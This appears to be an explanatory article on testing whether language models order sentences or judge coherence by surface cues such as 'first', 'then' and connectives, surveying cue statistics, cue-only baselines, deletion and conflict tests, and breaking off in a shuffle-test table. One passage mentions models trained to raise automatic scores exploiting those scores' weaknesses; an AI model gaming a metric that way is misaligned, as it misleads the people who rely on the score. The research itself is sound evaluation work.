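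Applying the criterion requires establishing that the content settles the order, for instance by checking whether people agree on the order when they see the text without its order words. The altered text also mustn't be harder in other ways. Joshi and colleagues tested a model, RoBERTa, on sentence pairs that share most of their words although one does not follow from the other. Its accuracy was 93.6 per cent on one set of such pairs and 56.2 per cent on another, which contained constructions that were rare in its training data. Testing on only the second set would have made the model look far more dependent on shared words than testing on only the first.

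## How can reliance on order words be measured?

Researchers can't tell from an ordering score what a model used to order the text, so they need other measurements. They can look for the words a model is most sensitive to, count how often a cue points to the right answer, or train a model on the cues alone. More direct tests remove the cue from the text or make it contradict the content.

### Sensitivity and dependence

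The saliency maps of 2016 show the effect of very slight changes to a word's vector. Removing a word is a large change, and its effect can be quite different. Suppose a model orders two sentences entirely by the word "second", and its probability for the right order is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−cs)),

where s is 1 with the word and 0 without it, and c is the weight the model gives to the word. The gradient of p with respect to s is then c · p(1 − p).

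| Weight c | p with the word | p without it | Fall after removal | Gradient with the word present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.015 |

The model with the larger weight loses more than twice as much when the word is removed, but its gradient is 13 times smaller because its probability is already so close to 1 that a slight change in s hardly affects it. Comparing gradients between texts or between models can therefore be badly misleading. Comparing words within one text is safer, because in this simple model the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word. Even then, deleting "second" from one sentence may change nothing if "first" in the other is enough for the network.

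Attention maps of newer models can be hard to interpret for another reason. *Is Everything in Order?* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Brahman and Chaturvedi, 2021) presented Re-BART, a version of the pretrained network BART fine-tuned for sentence ordering. It receives the shuffled sentences, each with a marker such as S1 in front, and outputs the markers' positions in the right order. When the researchers plotted its attention, meaning how much it draws on each part of the input at each step, they found that it attended mainly to the tokens next to the markers. They suppose that these tokens already carry information from the whole sentence, in which case the map can't show which of the sentence's words mattered.

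A map is still an easy way to find words worth testing, but showing whether the model depends on them requires tests that change the text.

### Counting cues in the data

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, devised three statistics, calculated from the data, for how much a model could gain from a cue. They studied a test in which each item gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The model has to choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In this example, the right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

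For a cue word and a test with n items of this kind:

- Applicability is the number of items in which the word occurs in one candidate answer but not in the other.
- Productivity is the share of those items in which the candidate with the word is the right one.
- Coverage is applicability divided by n.

The same statistics work for ordering if the two candidates are sentences and the task is to pick the earlier one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such pairs, "first" occurs in exactly one of the two sentences in 120 pairs, and that sentence comes earlier in 102 of them. The applicability of "first" is 120, its productivity is 102/120 = 0.85, and its coverage is 120/1,000 = 0.12. A program that picks the sentence with "first" as the earlier one and guesses on the other 880 pairs can expect to get 102 + 440 = 542 right, or 54.2 per cent. The cue is very reliable, but because it is rare it adds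 only about four points to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The productivity of "second" will probably be below 0.5, since the sentence containing it tends to come later. A program can use this cue just as well by picking the other sentence as the earlier one. Pairs with "first" in one sentence and "second" in the other need to be counted separately, but Niven and Kao counted only single words and two-word sequences.

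The strongest cue Niven and Kao found was "not", which had a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole data set. A program that chose the statement with "not" and otherwise guessed would therefore score about 57 per cent. On the test items alone, productivity was only 0.52, and the same program would score 51.5 per cent. BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, so "not" alone can't explain the result. Niven and Kao also found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "cannot", and observed that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did. Cue statistics show which cues a model could exploit, but finding out whether it uses them requires a separate test.

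### Training on the cues alone

A cue-only baseline is a model or rule that sees only the surface cues. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the pairs of candidate statements without the claim or the reason, so there was no argument to understand. Its best run still scored 71 per cent.

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, ran a similar test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Given only the second sentence, RoBERTa was right 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Connectives can be even stronger cues. Liu, Wan and Strube (2024), in *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, cite a classifier by Pitler and Nenkova that identified the relation between two passages with more than 90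 per cent accuracy, using only the connective in the text.

For sentence ordering, the program that used only five opening phrases is a baseline of this kind. A more thorough version would blank out every word except the order words and stock phrases, and train an ordinary ordering model on what remained. If that model scored nearly as well as one trained on the full text, a high score on the test would be poor evidence of understanding. The full-text model might still have used the content, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways.

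Niven and Kao went further and concluded from their baselines that cues accounted for BERT's whole score of 77 per cent. BERT's best run scored 71 per cent on the candidate statements alone, 75 when the reason was added and 73 when the claim was added instead. They added the gains of four and two points to 71 to reach 77. This arithmetic is unconvincing because it uses only the best runs. The median run scored 67.5 per cent on the statements alone, 57.4 with the reason and 50.3 with the claim, so the extra information made a typical run worse.

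Their next experiment is much better evidence. They added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other statement the right choice, so each cue in the statements appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT averaged 50 per cent on this balanced test, no better than guessing, and its best run reached 53. It had learned from only 1,210 training items, so the result doesn't rule out that it could learn to follow arguments from other data.

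### Removing the words

An experimenter can delete the order words and measure how far the model's score falls. Deleting them only at test time tests the original model, but on texts unlike those it trained on, which may cause some of the fall. Deleting a similar number of other words from the same texts would give some idea of how much of the fall comes from this mismatch.

The alternative is to delete order words from the training texts too, and train again. This makes the altered texts familiar, but it produces a different model, trained without the cue. A good score shows that the task can be solved without order words. The original model may still have relied on them, because it did not have to learn anything else.

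Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2021), in *Is the Understanding of Explicit Discourse Relations Required in Machine Reading Comprehension?*, used both methods on reading tests. In one of these, SQuAD 1.1, the answer to each question is a stretch of a given passage. They replaced connectives with a token for an unknown word, so that the answers stayed in the same place. The scores below measure how much the answers of a BERT model trained on the original passages overlap with the right answers.

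| Change to the test passages | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6 |
| Sentences with connectives shuffled | 86.2 |
| No words that can mean one event came before another, such as "afterward" and "later" | 88.0 |
| No words that can express a cause | 78.6 |
| The same, but sparing words that rarely express a cause | 85.1 |

The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on the list of words. Many connectives that can express a cause usually serve another purpose, and deleting them damages the text in other ways. An experiment with order words would have the same problem, because "first" and "second" don't always state a sentence's position.

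Wu and colleagues also deleted all connectives from both the training and the test texts. This lowered the score of ALBERT, a stronger relative of BERT, from 94.4 to 92.4. They conclude that most of the questions don't require understanding the relations that connectives express. The result doesn't show how well the models understand connectives. The two experiments used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference retraining makes.

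The same model can depend heavily on one connective and hardly at all on another. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) describes programs that identify the relations between clauses in Japanese. One program, built on the language model Llama 3, labelled 46 relations as contrasts when the second clause contained "demo" ("but"). After "demo" was deleted, it changed 44 of those labels. Deleting "sositara" (roughly "then") did not substantially change how well the programs recognised the relation that usually goes with it.

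Li and colleagues ran a test that is closer to sentence ordering. They compared nine ways of turning a sentence into a vector, and in one task a program had to detect sentences in which two clauses had been swapped, such as "I am sick because I go to the doctor". Methods that average word vectors were wrong 46 to 50 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing, while the larger of two BERT models was wrong 29 per cent of the time. Hiding the connective raised errors overall across their tasks, but the size of the increase varied by connective. The researchers discuss "and", "but" and "or" for the swapped clauses, so the experiment offers little evidence about "first" or "then".

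### When removal changes the right answer

A fall in the score is also hard to interpret if readers would understand the altered text differently. Liu, Wan and Strube took 100 passages with connectives from the Penn Discourse TreeBank, deleted the connectives, and had two trained students label the relations. In 37 passages, the new label differed from the original.

One of their examples reads, "Crossland Savings Bank's stock plummeted. Then management recommended a suspension of dividend payments." With "then", the stock fell first. Without it, the recommendation seems to be the reason for the fall, which would mean that it came first. Deleting "then" therefore removes the evidence an ordering model has for the author's order. If the model put the recommendation before the fall, the text would still make sense, but the score would count that order as wrong.

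In other passages the relation became ambiguous or disappeared. To check a larger number, Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa to identify relations without connectives and compared its predictions with and without them. Including the connective changed about 30 per cent of the predictions where the writer had used one, but only about 5 per cent where the writer had used none and annotators had supplied a suitable one. Writers apparently tend to include a connective when the reader needs it, so texts with connectives are not a random sample.

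Of the four factors they examined, the connective's grammatical role correlated most strongly with these changes, though only moderately, at about 0.4. Deleting a conjunction such as "because" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Order words are often adverbs, such as "then" or "finally", and deleting them usually leaves the sentence grammatical, though it may change the meaning, as the bank example shows.

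These changes also affect retraining. If an experimenter deletes "then" from thousands of training texts but keeps the original sentence orders as the correct answers, some of those answers become arbitrary. Liu and colleagues blame a similar mismatch for the poor results of classifiers trained on texts with deleted connectives.

A small fall in score after order words are removed is also ambiguous, because a model may use "finally" when it is there and something else when it isn't. Chen and colleagues found a possible parallel in their experiments with scrambled words. For sentences that RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, it tended to keep its answer when the remaining words made the original order easy to recover, although the uncertainty range for this effect just includes zero. For example, "Is chasing two balls the cat" is still intelligible because balls don't chase cats.

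### Setting the words against the content

A conflict test can detect a dependence on order words that removing those words misses. The table shows how often four hypothetical programs would correctly order the first and last steps of the egg recipe, including the version with "First" and "Finally" swapped, and the two reasons for moving house. The correct order is the cooking order for the recipe and the order given by the ordinals for the reasons.

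| What the program uses | Recipe as written | Order words removed | Order words swapped | Reasons for moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only order words | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Only content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Order words if there are any, otherwise content | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Content if it settles the order, otherwise order words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the order words reveals faulty reliance in the first program but not in the third, which can order the recipe by content but stops doing so when the text contains a "First". Swapping the order words reveals it in both. Only the second and fourth programs avoid faulty reliance, and the second fails on the reasons for moving because it ignores order words altogether. A good test therefore needs texts like the recipe and texts like the reasons for moving.

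The best-known template for such a test is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues designed in 2019. It tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and it includes pairs in which shared words point to the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president was advised by the doctor" but not from "The president advised the doctor", which has the same words in a different order.

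Kavumba and colleagues used HANS to test a version of RoBERTa trained on 16 examples for each possible answer. It was right 98.7 per cent of the time when the shared words pointed to the correct answer and 7.4 per cent when they didn't. Guessing would have given 50 per cent in both cases. A model that was merely confused by odd sentences should also score near 50 per cent, so 7.4 per cent is strong evidence that RoBERTa was following the shared words. Similarly, if a model puts pairs of recipe steps in the right order much less than half the time after the order words are swapped, it is probably following those words rather than being confused by unfamiliar wording.

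The swapped texts can also form a balanced test like Niven and Kao's. The test would include each original recipe and a copy with the order words exchanged, and the right answer for both would be the order of the cooking. The step marked "First" would then come before the step marked "Finally" in exactly half of such pairs, so a program that followed only the order words would score 50 per cent.

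A test can also remove the content cues but keep the connective. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) uses invented events, as in "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened", and the model has to identify which event started first. Because the events are invented, the answer has to come from "once". Picking the event mentioned first isn't enough, because the sentence could also be "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place". The set covers 24 temporal connectives, half for each order of events. Such a test would help explain a good result on swapped recipes, because a model that fails with invented events may have ordered the recipes correctly only because it can't interpret the order words.

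### Averages

Even a good test can give a misleading impression if researchers report only the overall score. Suppose that 20 per cent of texts contain order words and that a model restores the order of 80 per cent of these, but of only 30 per cent of the rest. Its perfect match ratio is

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 16 + 24 = 40 per cent.

If the experimenter removes the order words and the model then does no better on the texts that contained them than on the others, the overall ratio falls by 10 points to 30 per cent. On the texts that lost a cue, it falls by 50 points, from 80 to 30. In general, the overall fall is the fall on the affected texts multiplied by their share of all texts. If only 5 per cent of texts had order words, the same dependence would lower the overall ratio by 2.5 points, which a researcher might well dismiss.

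Results from COPA, a test of everyday causes and effects with two possible answers per item, show the same problem in real data. Kavumba and colleagues first scrambled the words within the answers, so that a model would have to depend mainly on surface cues. They put the items that most of their models could still solve in one group and the rest in a second. After training on 100 normal examples, RoBERTa scored 81.7 per cent overall, with 87.9 per cent on the first group and 54.2 per cent on the second, which is barely better than guessing.

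The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the cues, because items that a model can't solve in scrambled form may simply be harder. The result also depends on which cue is tested. When the researchers grouped the items by whether a model could solve them from the answers alone, the same RoBERTa scored 84.6 and 80.0 per cent on the two groups. It therefore seems to have relied much less on cues within the answers than on cues linking question and answer.

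For HANS, the model followed a rule very consistently, but the plain average of 98.7 and 7.4 is 53 per cent, which would look like guessing to anyone who saw only that figure.

Studies of text ordering usually break down their results by features other than order words. In *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, Anika and Miah (2025) had five language models put recipe steps in order and reported scores by the number of steps and by how far shuffling had moved the steps. Those scores could also be grouped by whether the text contains order words, without running the models again. This would be only a start, because texts with and without order words may differ in length or difficulty. Comparing the same text with and without its order words avoids this problem.

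### Tests on sentence ordering itself

Re-BART's developers tried to check whether their model had learned coherence or was "just over-fitting on the data". They trained it on five-sentence stories, using random orders instead of the original ones as the right answers. It then put about 20 per cent of sentences in the right position, as random guessing would, compared with 90.8 per cent after normal training.

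This experiment doesn't show whether a model relies on order words or content. When the target order is random, "first" no longer predicts an early position, and neither does an event that must have happened before the others. A model that relied only on order words would therefore fail in the same way as one that relied only on content. The result does suggest that the input format doesn't reveal the target order.

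Re-BART was best at placing first and last sentences, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues conjecture that it picks up on "shallow stylistic cues" there. They point to the stock phrases in abstracts and to the stories, which introduce their main character by name in the first sentence.

Another Re-BART experiment gives some indication of how much stock phrases matter. After training on film plots from Wikipedia, the model restored the exact order of 54.1 per cent of the NIPS abstracts, compared with 57.0 per cent after training on abstracts from the same collection. The difference was larger on the AAN abstracts, at 64.5 against 73.5 per cent. Film plots don't begin with "In this paper, we propose", so the model can't have learned from them that this phrase opens an abstract, although the phrase may have appeared in BART's pretraining data. Both plots and abstracts can contain "then" and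 "finally", so testing on another kind of text reveals more about stock phrases than about order words.

Iter, Guu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models*, came closer to measuring this reliance. They trained BERT further to predict which passage stands a given distance before or after another, and named the resulting model CONPONO. BERT and CONPONO then had to decide whether two neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia were in the right order. The researchers counted how often 13 connectives appeared in the pairs that only one model got right. Compared with the training data, connectives were 15 per cent more frequent in the pairs that only CONPONO got right and 11 per cent more frequent in those that only BERT got right. Random samples of the same size varied by about 1 per cent.

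The counts don't really support Iter and colleagues' inference that both models rely "heavily" on connectives. Every pair that only one model got right is a pair that the other got wrong, so connectives were unusually frequent in each model's failures as well as its successes. The pairs that both models got right would be more informative, but the comparison leaves them out. The list of connectives includes "then", "before" and "after", but not "first", "second" or "finally".

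The researchers also looked at some of the individual pairs. CONPONO ordered one pair correctly that BERT did not. Its first sentence begins with "Although" and introduces Black Mountain College, and its second begins "It launched a remarkable number of the artists". The pronoun "It" is better evidence of the order than "although", but finding out which word CONPONO used would require deleting each in turn.

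Six searches of arXiv found no experiment that removes or swaps order words in sentence ordering, though one may exist elsewhere. Anika and Miah used a language model to select 1,740 recipes whose steps must follow a strict order. These recipes would suit a conflict test, which needs such an order, although people should check the selection. The printed example, an apple and cheese casserole, contains no order words. An experimenter could add "First" and "Finally" to the right or wrong steps of such a recipe and compare the orders a model returns.

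## Do coherence models notice a wrong connective?

A wrong connective can make a text incoherent even when every sentence is in its original place. "The bus broke down, so we arrived early" would make sense with "but" instead of "so". A model that understands connectives should therefore score a text lower with an unsuitable connective than with a suitable one. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tested this on neural models, most of them tiny by current standards.

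### Replacing connectives in newspaper articles

The largest test of coherence models is *How coherent are neural models of coherence?* (Pishdad, Fancellu and colleagues, 2020), which used *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Discourse TreeBank. To alter a sentence, the researchers hid its connective, had BERT predict the missing text, and chose one of BERT's 20 most likely guesses that differed in meaning from the original. In their example, "At the same time, six ANC colleagues" becomes "Thereafter, six ANC colleagues". Both versions are fluent, but the altered one places the colleagues' reunion with their families after another event instead of at the same time.

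Pishdad and colleagues replaced the connectives in either every sentence that had one or a random half of those sentences. The replacements came either from a different broad category of meaning or from another subcategory of the same one, which gives four conditions. The models had to score each original article above its altered copy, so guessing would be right half the time.

They trained and tested four models:

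- SentAvg turns each sentence into a vector with an LSTM and averages the vectors.
- ParSeq uses further LSTMs to combine sentences into paragraphs and paragraphs into a document.
- CohLSTM compares neighbouring sentences and looks for patterns in how similar they are.
- UNC also compares neighbouring sentences, but adds a summary of the whole document and starts from word vectors that depend on context.

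The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with their scores on the ordinary shuffle test for the same articles.

| Model | Different category, all | Different category, half | Same category, all | Same category, half | Shuffle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentAvg | 79.74 | 68.06 | 74.62 | 67.93 | – |
| ParSeq | 63.71 | 57.68 | 70.70 | 61.59 | 91.00 |
| CohLSTM | 79.04 | 74.11 | 84.99 | 78.76 | 61.96 |
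| UNC | 95.11 | 96.89 | 96.46 | 96.77 | 92.85 |

UNC's scores of 95 to 97 per cent may not mean that it handles connectives well. A replacement from a different category usually changes the meaning more than one from the same category, so it should be easier to detect. But ParSeq and CohLSTM did worse on different-category replacements, and UNC did about equally well on both kinds.

SentAvg's result is even more suspicious. The model has no shuffle score because an average is the same in any order, so its output can't depend on which sentence came before "Thereafter". Yet it reached 79.74 per cent, slightly more than CohLSTM in the same condition. Some connectives, such as "because", join two clauses of one sentence, and SentAvg could in principle use the meaning of those clauses to detect a wrong connective. When a connective refers back to an earlier sentence, the model has little to use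 except the wording.

### A surface cue inside the test

Pishdad and colleagues expected wrong connectives to be harder to detect than shuffled sentences. When CohLSTM did better on the connectives, they examined their data and found that the replacements were heavily skewed. BERT had replaced more than 85 per cent of the occurrences of "and" with "but", "or" or "as".

A model could exploit this by counting connectives. Suppose an article uses "and" as a connective six times and "but" three times. In the altered copy, all six "and"s have become other words, so even if all three "but"s have become "and", the copy has only three "and"s. Choosing the version with more "and"s then gives the right answer, whatever the article is about. The models had plenty of opportunity to learn such a rule from their training set of 1,743 articles, with up to 20 altered copies of each.

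Pishdad and colleagues wrote that further analysis was needed to tell whether CohLSTM or UNC had used this bias. A baseline given only how often each connective occurred would have been a good start. A fairer test would use replacements that kept every connective equally common in the original and altered texts.

Another weakness of the test is that nobody checked whether the altered articles were less coherent. Aktaş and Roth (2025), in *Information-Theoretic and Prompt-Based Evaluation of Discourse Connective Edits in Instructional Text Revisions*, looked at 100 cases in which an editor of the how-to site wikiHow had replaced one connective with another. Three annotators compared the versions. By majority vote, only the new connective worked in 11 cases, only the old one worked in 8, and both were plausible in the other 81. Editors are trying to improve a text, so their replacements are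 probably harmless more often than BERT's. Still, some of BERT's must have been harmless, especially those from the same category, and a model that rejects a harmless replacement is responding to something other than incoherence.

Pishdad and colleagues designed their test because they distrusted the shuffle test, but their own test turned out to have a surface cue too. Conflict tests carry the same risk, because altering a text can leave traces.

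### Wrong endings

The same four models also had to choose between two endings for a short story. In one story, Karen's new roommate takes her to an exhilarating concert. The right ending is that the two become good friends, and the wrong one is that Karen hates her roommate. People wrote both endings. In an easier version, the wrong ending was the last sentence of some other story.

| Model | Wrong ending from another story | Wrong ending written for this story |
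|---|---|---|
| SentAvg | 75.18% | 50.86% |
| ParSeq | 81.41% | 50.48% |
| CohLSTM | 92.62% | 49.97% |
| UNC | 92.22% | 73.87% |

CohLSTM and UNC are equally good at rejecting an ending from another story, but on the written endings CohLSTM does no better than guessing. A model can reject an ending from another story by its topic, as with the unrelated sentences that Logeswaran and colleagues added. Both written endings mention Karen and her roommate, so choosing between them takes some idea of how people feel after a good evening out. Pishdad and colleagues point out that rejecting random endings doesn't show that a model captures the coherence readers care about.

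UNC's 73.87 per cent is well above chance but slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same stories to decide when to stop training and to report the score. The endings also contain a surface cue. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) describes a classifier that chose the right ending for 72.4 per cent of stories by looking only at the endings, apparently because people write differently when they are asked for a wrong one. The problem remains in a revised version of the test, on which a model in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) scored 82.0 per cent with the whole story and 69.1 per cent with only the endings.

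However, UNC probably did not learn this cue. Its training stories came without wrong endings, so Pishdad and colleagues used the last sentences of other stories instead. Those sentences were the right endings of their own stories, so their style could not reveal that they were wrong here. UNC's score is therefore better evidence of some understanding than the same score would be for a model trained on endings written to be wrong.

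### Thirty pairs altered by hand

Altering texts by hand avoids the regular patterns that an automatic method can introduce. Farag and colleagues took 30 pairs of neighbouring sentences from British news and business articles and wrote seven incoherent versions of each. In one pair, a government paper warns of the administrative burden of a no-deal Brexit, and the next sentence begins "It found large firms" and describes the forms they would have to fill in. The eight models had been trained on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles. The model that averages BERT's word vectors did best on the shuffle test and has its own column in the table.

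| Alteration | BERT-averaging model | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences swapped | 86.6% | 80.0–93.3% |
| Swapped, with "The paper" instead of "It" | 86.6% | 76.6–93.3% |
| Swapped, with "More specifically" before "it" | 93.3% | 76.6–96.6% |
| One sentence replaced by one from another text | 78.3% | 45.0–71.6% |
| One word replaced ("forms" by "cups") | 80.0% | 46.6–63.3% |
| Pronoun replaced ("It" by "He") | 76.6% | 53.3–70.0% |

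All the models were good at detecting swapped sentences, but most had trouble detecting a change in meaning when the sentences stayed in place. Most rows contain only 30 comparisons, so a model that guesses could easily score between a third and two thirds. The differences between the seven models are mostly too small to interpret.

The row with "More specifically" tests whether the models use a shortcut. Articles in the *Journal* rarely open with a pronoun, but later sentences do so more often, so a model could detect a swapped pair just because it begins with "It". Farag and colleagues put a phrase such as "More specifically" or "However" before the pronoun so that the pair no longer began with it. Accuracy stayed high, and they concluded that the models did not rely solely on such positional features.

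But "However" is an odd way to open an article, because there is nothing before it to contrast with. A model trained on shuffled articles may well have learned that such phrases don't come first, in which case the check replaced one positional cue with another. The version with "The paper" is more convincing because it has neither the pronoun nor the connective. Its wording is still a clue to the order, since writers usually introduce "a paper" before they call it "the paper", but this is a real connection between the two sentences.

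A larger test gave similar results. Farag and colleagues took the first two sentences of 1,871 short stories and either swapped them or replaced the second with one from another story. Seven models detected 69 to 85 per cent of the swaps but only 49 to 55 per cent of the replacements. The BERT-averaging model detected 75 per cent of the swaps and 71 per cent of the replacements. Two people who judged 100 of the replacements averaged 94.5 per cent. After the researchers trained a small extra layer on such examples, the BERT-averaging model detected 94.8 per cent of the replacements, while the others stayed between 51 and 69 per cent. Its word vectors evidently already contained the necessary information, although the task may require only matching the topics of the two sentences.

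### Surprise after a wrong connective

A language model can take such a test without any special training. Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | earlier words).

Beyer and colleagues took passages from European Parliament debates, replaced one of seven connectives with another, and compared the average surprisal of the text after the connective. A word's surprisal rises as its probability falls, from 1 at a probability of 1/2 to 3 at 1/8. A model passed if the average was higher in the altered passage. This design avoids the cue in Pishdad and colleagues' data, because the connective's own frequency doesn't enter into the average and a model that hasn't trained on altered texts can't have learned which replacements are typical.

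They tested a small GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on online discussions. For connectives that express time, GPT-2 passed about 85 per cent of the time on average. Causal connectives were harder. Averaged over the six replacements, it passed 78 per cent of the time when the original was a causal "since" and 61 per cent when it was a causal "as". (The paper gives 66 and 52 per cent, apparently because it divides by seven.)

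Many of these scores are hard to interpret because some replacements mean the same as the original. In "As it was late, we went home", "since" would work just as well. When the author had written a causal "since" and the replacement was "as", GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the text that followed "since" in 78 per cent of cases. When the author had written "as" and the replacement was "since", it did so in 72 per cent. The first result gives a good score of 0.78 and the second a bad score of 0.28, but both show the same preference for "since".

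Grammar and punctuation can also reveal a replacement. GPT-2 did best, at 98 to 99 per cent, on passages in which "as" was a preposition, where most of the replacements are ungrammatical. In the paper's example, "We were also outraged, however, at the tolerance", the altered version replaces "however" with "since" and keeps the comma after it. A comma is normal after "however" but very unusual after "since", so the surprisal could rise even if the model does not understand the contrast. Beyer and colleagues had not yet collected human judgements of their altered passages, and described their overall coherence results as mixed.

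Li and colleagues compared methods for turning sentences into vectors. Hiding connectives lowered the performance of methods that ignore word order about as much as that of methods that use it. A connective can be useful merely as a cue. In one collection of film reviews, 58 per cent of those containing "instead" were negative and only 20 per cent positive. Exchanging "because" for "but" or another connective did more harm to the methods that use word order, which suggests that these methods also took some account of what the connective joined.

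### Choosing the right connective

*Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) tested whether eight versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT could fill in a missing connective without further training. On 17,476 passages from the Penn Discourse TreeBank, the models ranked the author's connective above 65 others in 42 to 66 per cent of cases. This is far better than chance, but much of the accuracy came from common words. The best model was right 79 per cent of the time for connectives such as "and" and "also", but 34 per cent for those that mark a result, such as "so" and "therefore". When BERT and RoBERTa were wrong, they chose "and" in a third to a half of cases.

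To control for such habits, Pandia and colleagues used 30 pairs of texts from an experiment on human readers. In one pair, Mr Brown needs glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. In one version he heads to the optician, which calls for "therefore". In the other he heads to the shoe shop, which calls for "however". To get a pair right, a model had to choose the right kind of connective in both versions. Guessing would succeed on about a quarter of pairs.

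Seven of the eight models were right in both versions of a pair in 0 to 10 per cent of pairs, and the largest ALBERT in 30 per cent. The smaller BERT was right in 73 per cent of the "however" versions and 27 per cent of the "therefore" versions, but never in both versions of a pair. Since the two figures add up to 100, it must have chosen the same kind of connective for both versions every time. The change from optician to shoe shop did not affect its choice. The 73 per cent alone would wrongly suggest that it understood "however" quite well.

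Another of their tests concerned time order. "Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth" suggests that she brushed them in bed, because readers usually take "and" to mean "and then". A writer can confirm this reading with "which is to say" or withdraw it with "in fact". The models had to prefer "before" in a restatement that followed "which is to say", and "after" in one that followed "in fact". They got both right in 2 to 20 per cent of 160 pairs, again below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The sentences are rather artificial, and no people took the same test, so the low scores are weaker evidence than those for Mr Brown.

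In a follow-up, the researchers changed "and" to "and then". In the sentences with "in fact", this should have made "after" less likely, because "after" now contradicted an explicit statement. But it became more likely in nearly every case, and so did "before" in the other sentences. This is what would happen if "then" made other words about time more probable, whatever order they expressed.

Models did better when they only had to process the text after a connective. Cong, Chersoni and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal*, used stories in which Liz either fails or aces a history exam, then goes home and celebrates. Celebrating is odd after a failure, but adding "Even so" makes it sensible after a failure and odd after a success. The table shows how much more surprising verbs like "celebrated" were after the event corresponding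 to Liz's failure than after the one corresponding to her success. With a connective, the difference should be negative.

| Model | No connective | "Even so" | "However" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 0.70 | 0.21 | −0.46 |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 1.04 | −0.23 | −0.72 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 2.14 | −0.54 | −0.86 |

"However" reversed the expectation in all three models. With "even so", only GPT-Neo's reversal was statistically significant. The reversal was also weaker than the original expectation, as it was for people who rated the stories' coherence from 1 to 5. Without a connective, they rated celebrating a failure 1.7 and celebrating a success 4.8. With "even so", the ratings were 3.3 and 2.4.

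This is the best evidence here that a model of that period used the meaning of a connective, though a simple rule could produce the same result in Liz's case. "Aced" and "celebrated" are positive and "failed" is negative, so the model could succeed just by predicting a change of tone after "however". Such a rule is harder to apply to invented words. *WUGNECTIVES* reports that 17 openly available language models in 2025 still performed close to chance when they had to infer facts about invented things from connectives such as "although".

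## Does learning to spot shuffled text teach coherence?

Order words are only one sign that a text has been shuffled. In a shuffled news article, "he" may come before the sentence that names the man, and the article may open with "However". A model trained on thousands of shuffled articles can learn to detect these signs. This may teach it what makes a text coherent, or only how to recognise shuffled text.

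Laban and colleagues' RoBERTa model scored 97.8 per cent on the shuffle test, but they suspected it had largely learned to recognise features specific to shuffled text. They thought the score mixed this ability with the ability to recognise incoherence, partly because models trained directly to raise other automatic scores had exploited weaknesses in those scores. They didn't test RoBERTa on any other task, so their experiment can't show how much each ability contributed.

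### Testing without training on shuffled text

Their remedy was a zero-shot shuffle test, which excludes any model that has trained on shuffled text. The model has to judge by what it learned from ordinary text. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, so its probability for a text of N words is a product:

P(text) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(w_N | w₁, …, w_(N−1)).

The model passes if it assigns the original a higher probability than the shuffled copy. BERT and RoBERTa predict a word from the words on both sides of it, so for these models Laban and colleagues hid each word in turn and averaged the log probabilities of the hidden words.

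The medium-sized GPT-2 picked the original over the shuffled version for 91.2 per cent of *Wall Street Journal* articles, 98.6 per cent of US bills and 88.9 per cent of Reddit posts. Before RoBERTa, the best model trained for the test had scored about 93 per cent on the newspaper articles. Laban and colleagues conclude that larger models do better, but on those articles the score rose from 47.2 per cent for the small GPT-2 to 91.2 per cent for the medium one, then fell to 73.2 per cent for the large one.

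The zero-shot rule stops a model from learning the signs of shuffling from the test's own examples, but it leaves order words such as "first" and "second" in the text. A language model learns from ordinary writing that "second" is more likely after "first", and can score the original higher for that reason alone. Researchers still measure coherence by shuffling. *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026) applies the test to stories, and *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (2025) uses the zero-shot version to score chains of events.

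### Shuffling blocks of sentences

Laban and colleagues also made the test harder by grouping every k consecutive sentences into a block and shuffling the blocks, keeping the sentence order within each block. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Block size | People, news | GPT-2 medium, news | GPT-2 medium, bills | GPT-2 medium, Reddit | GPT-2 medium, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
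| 1 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
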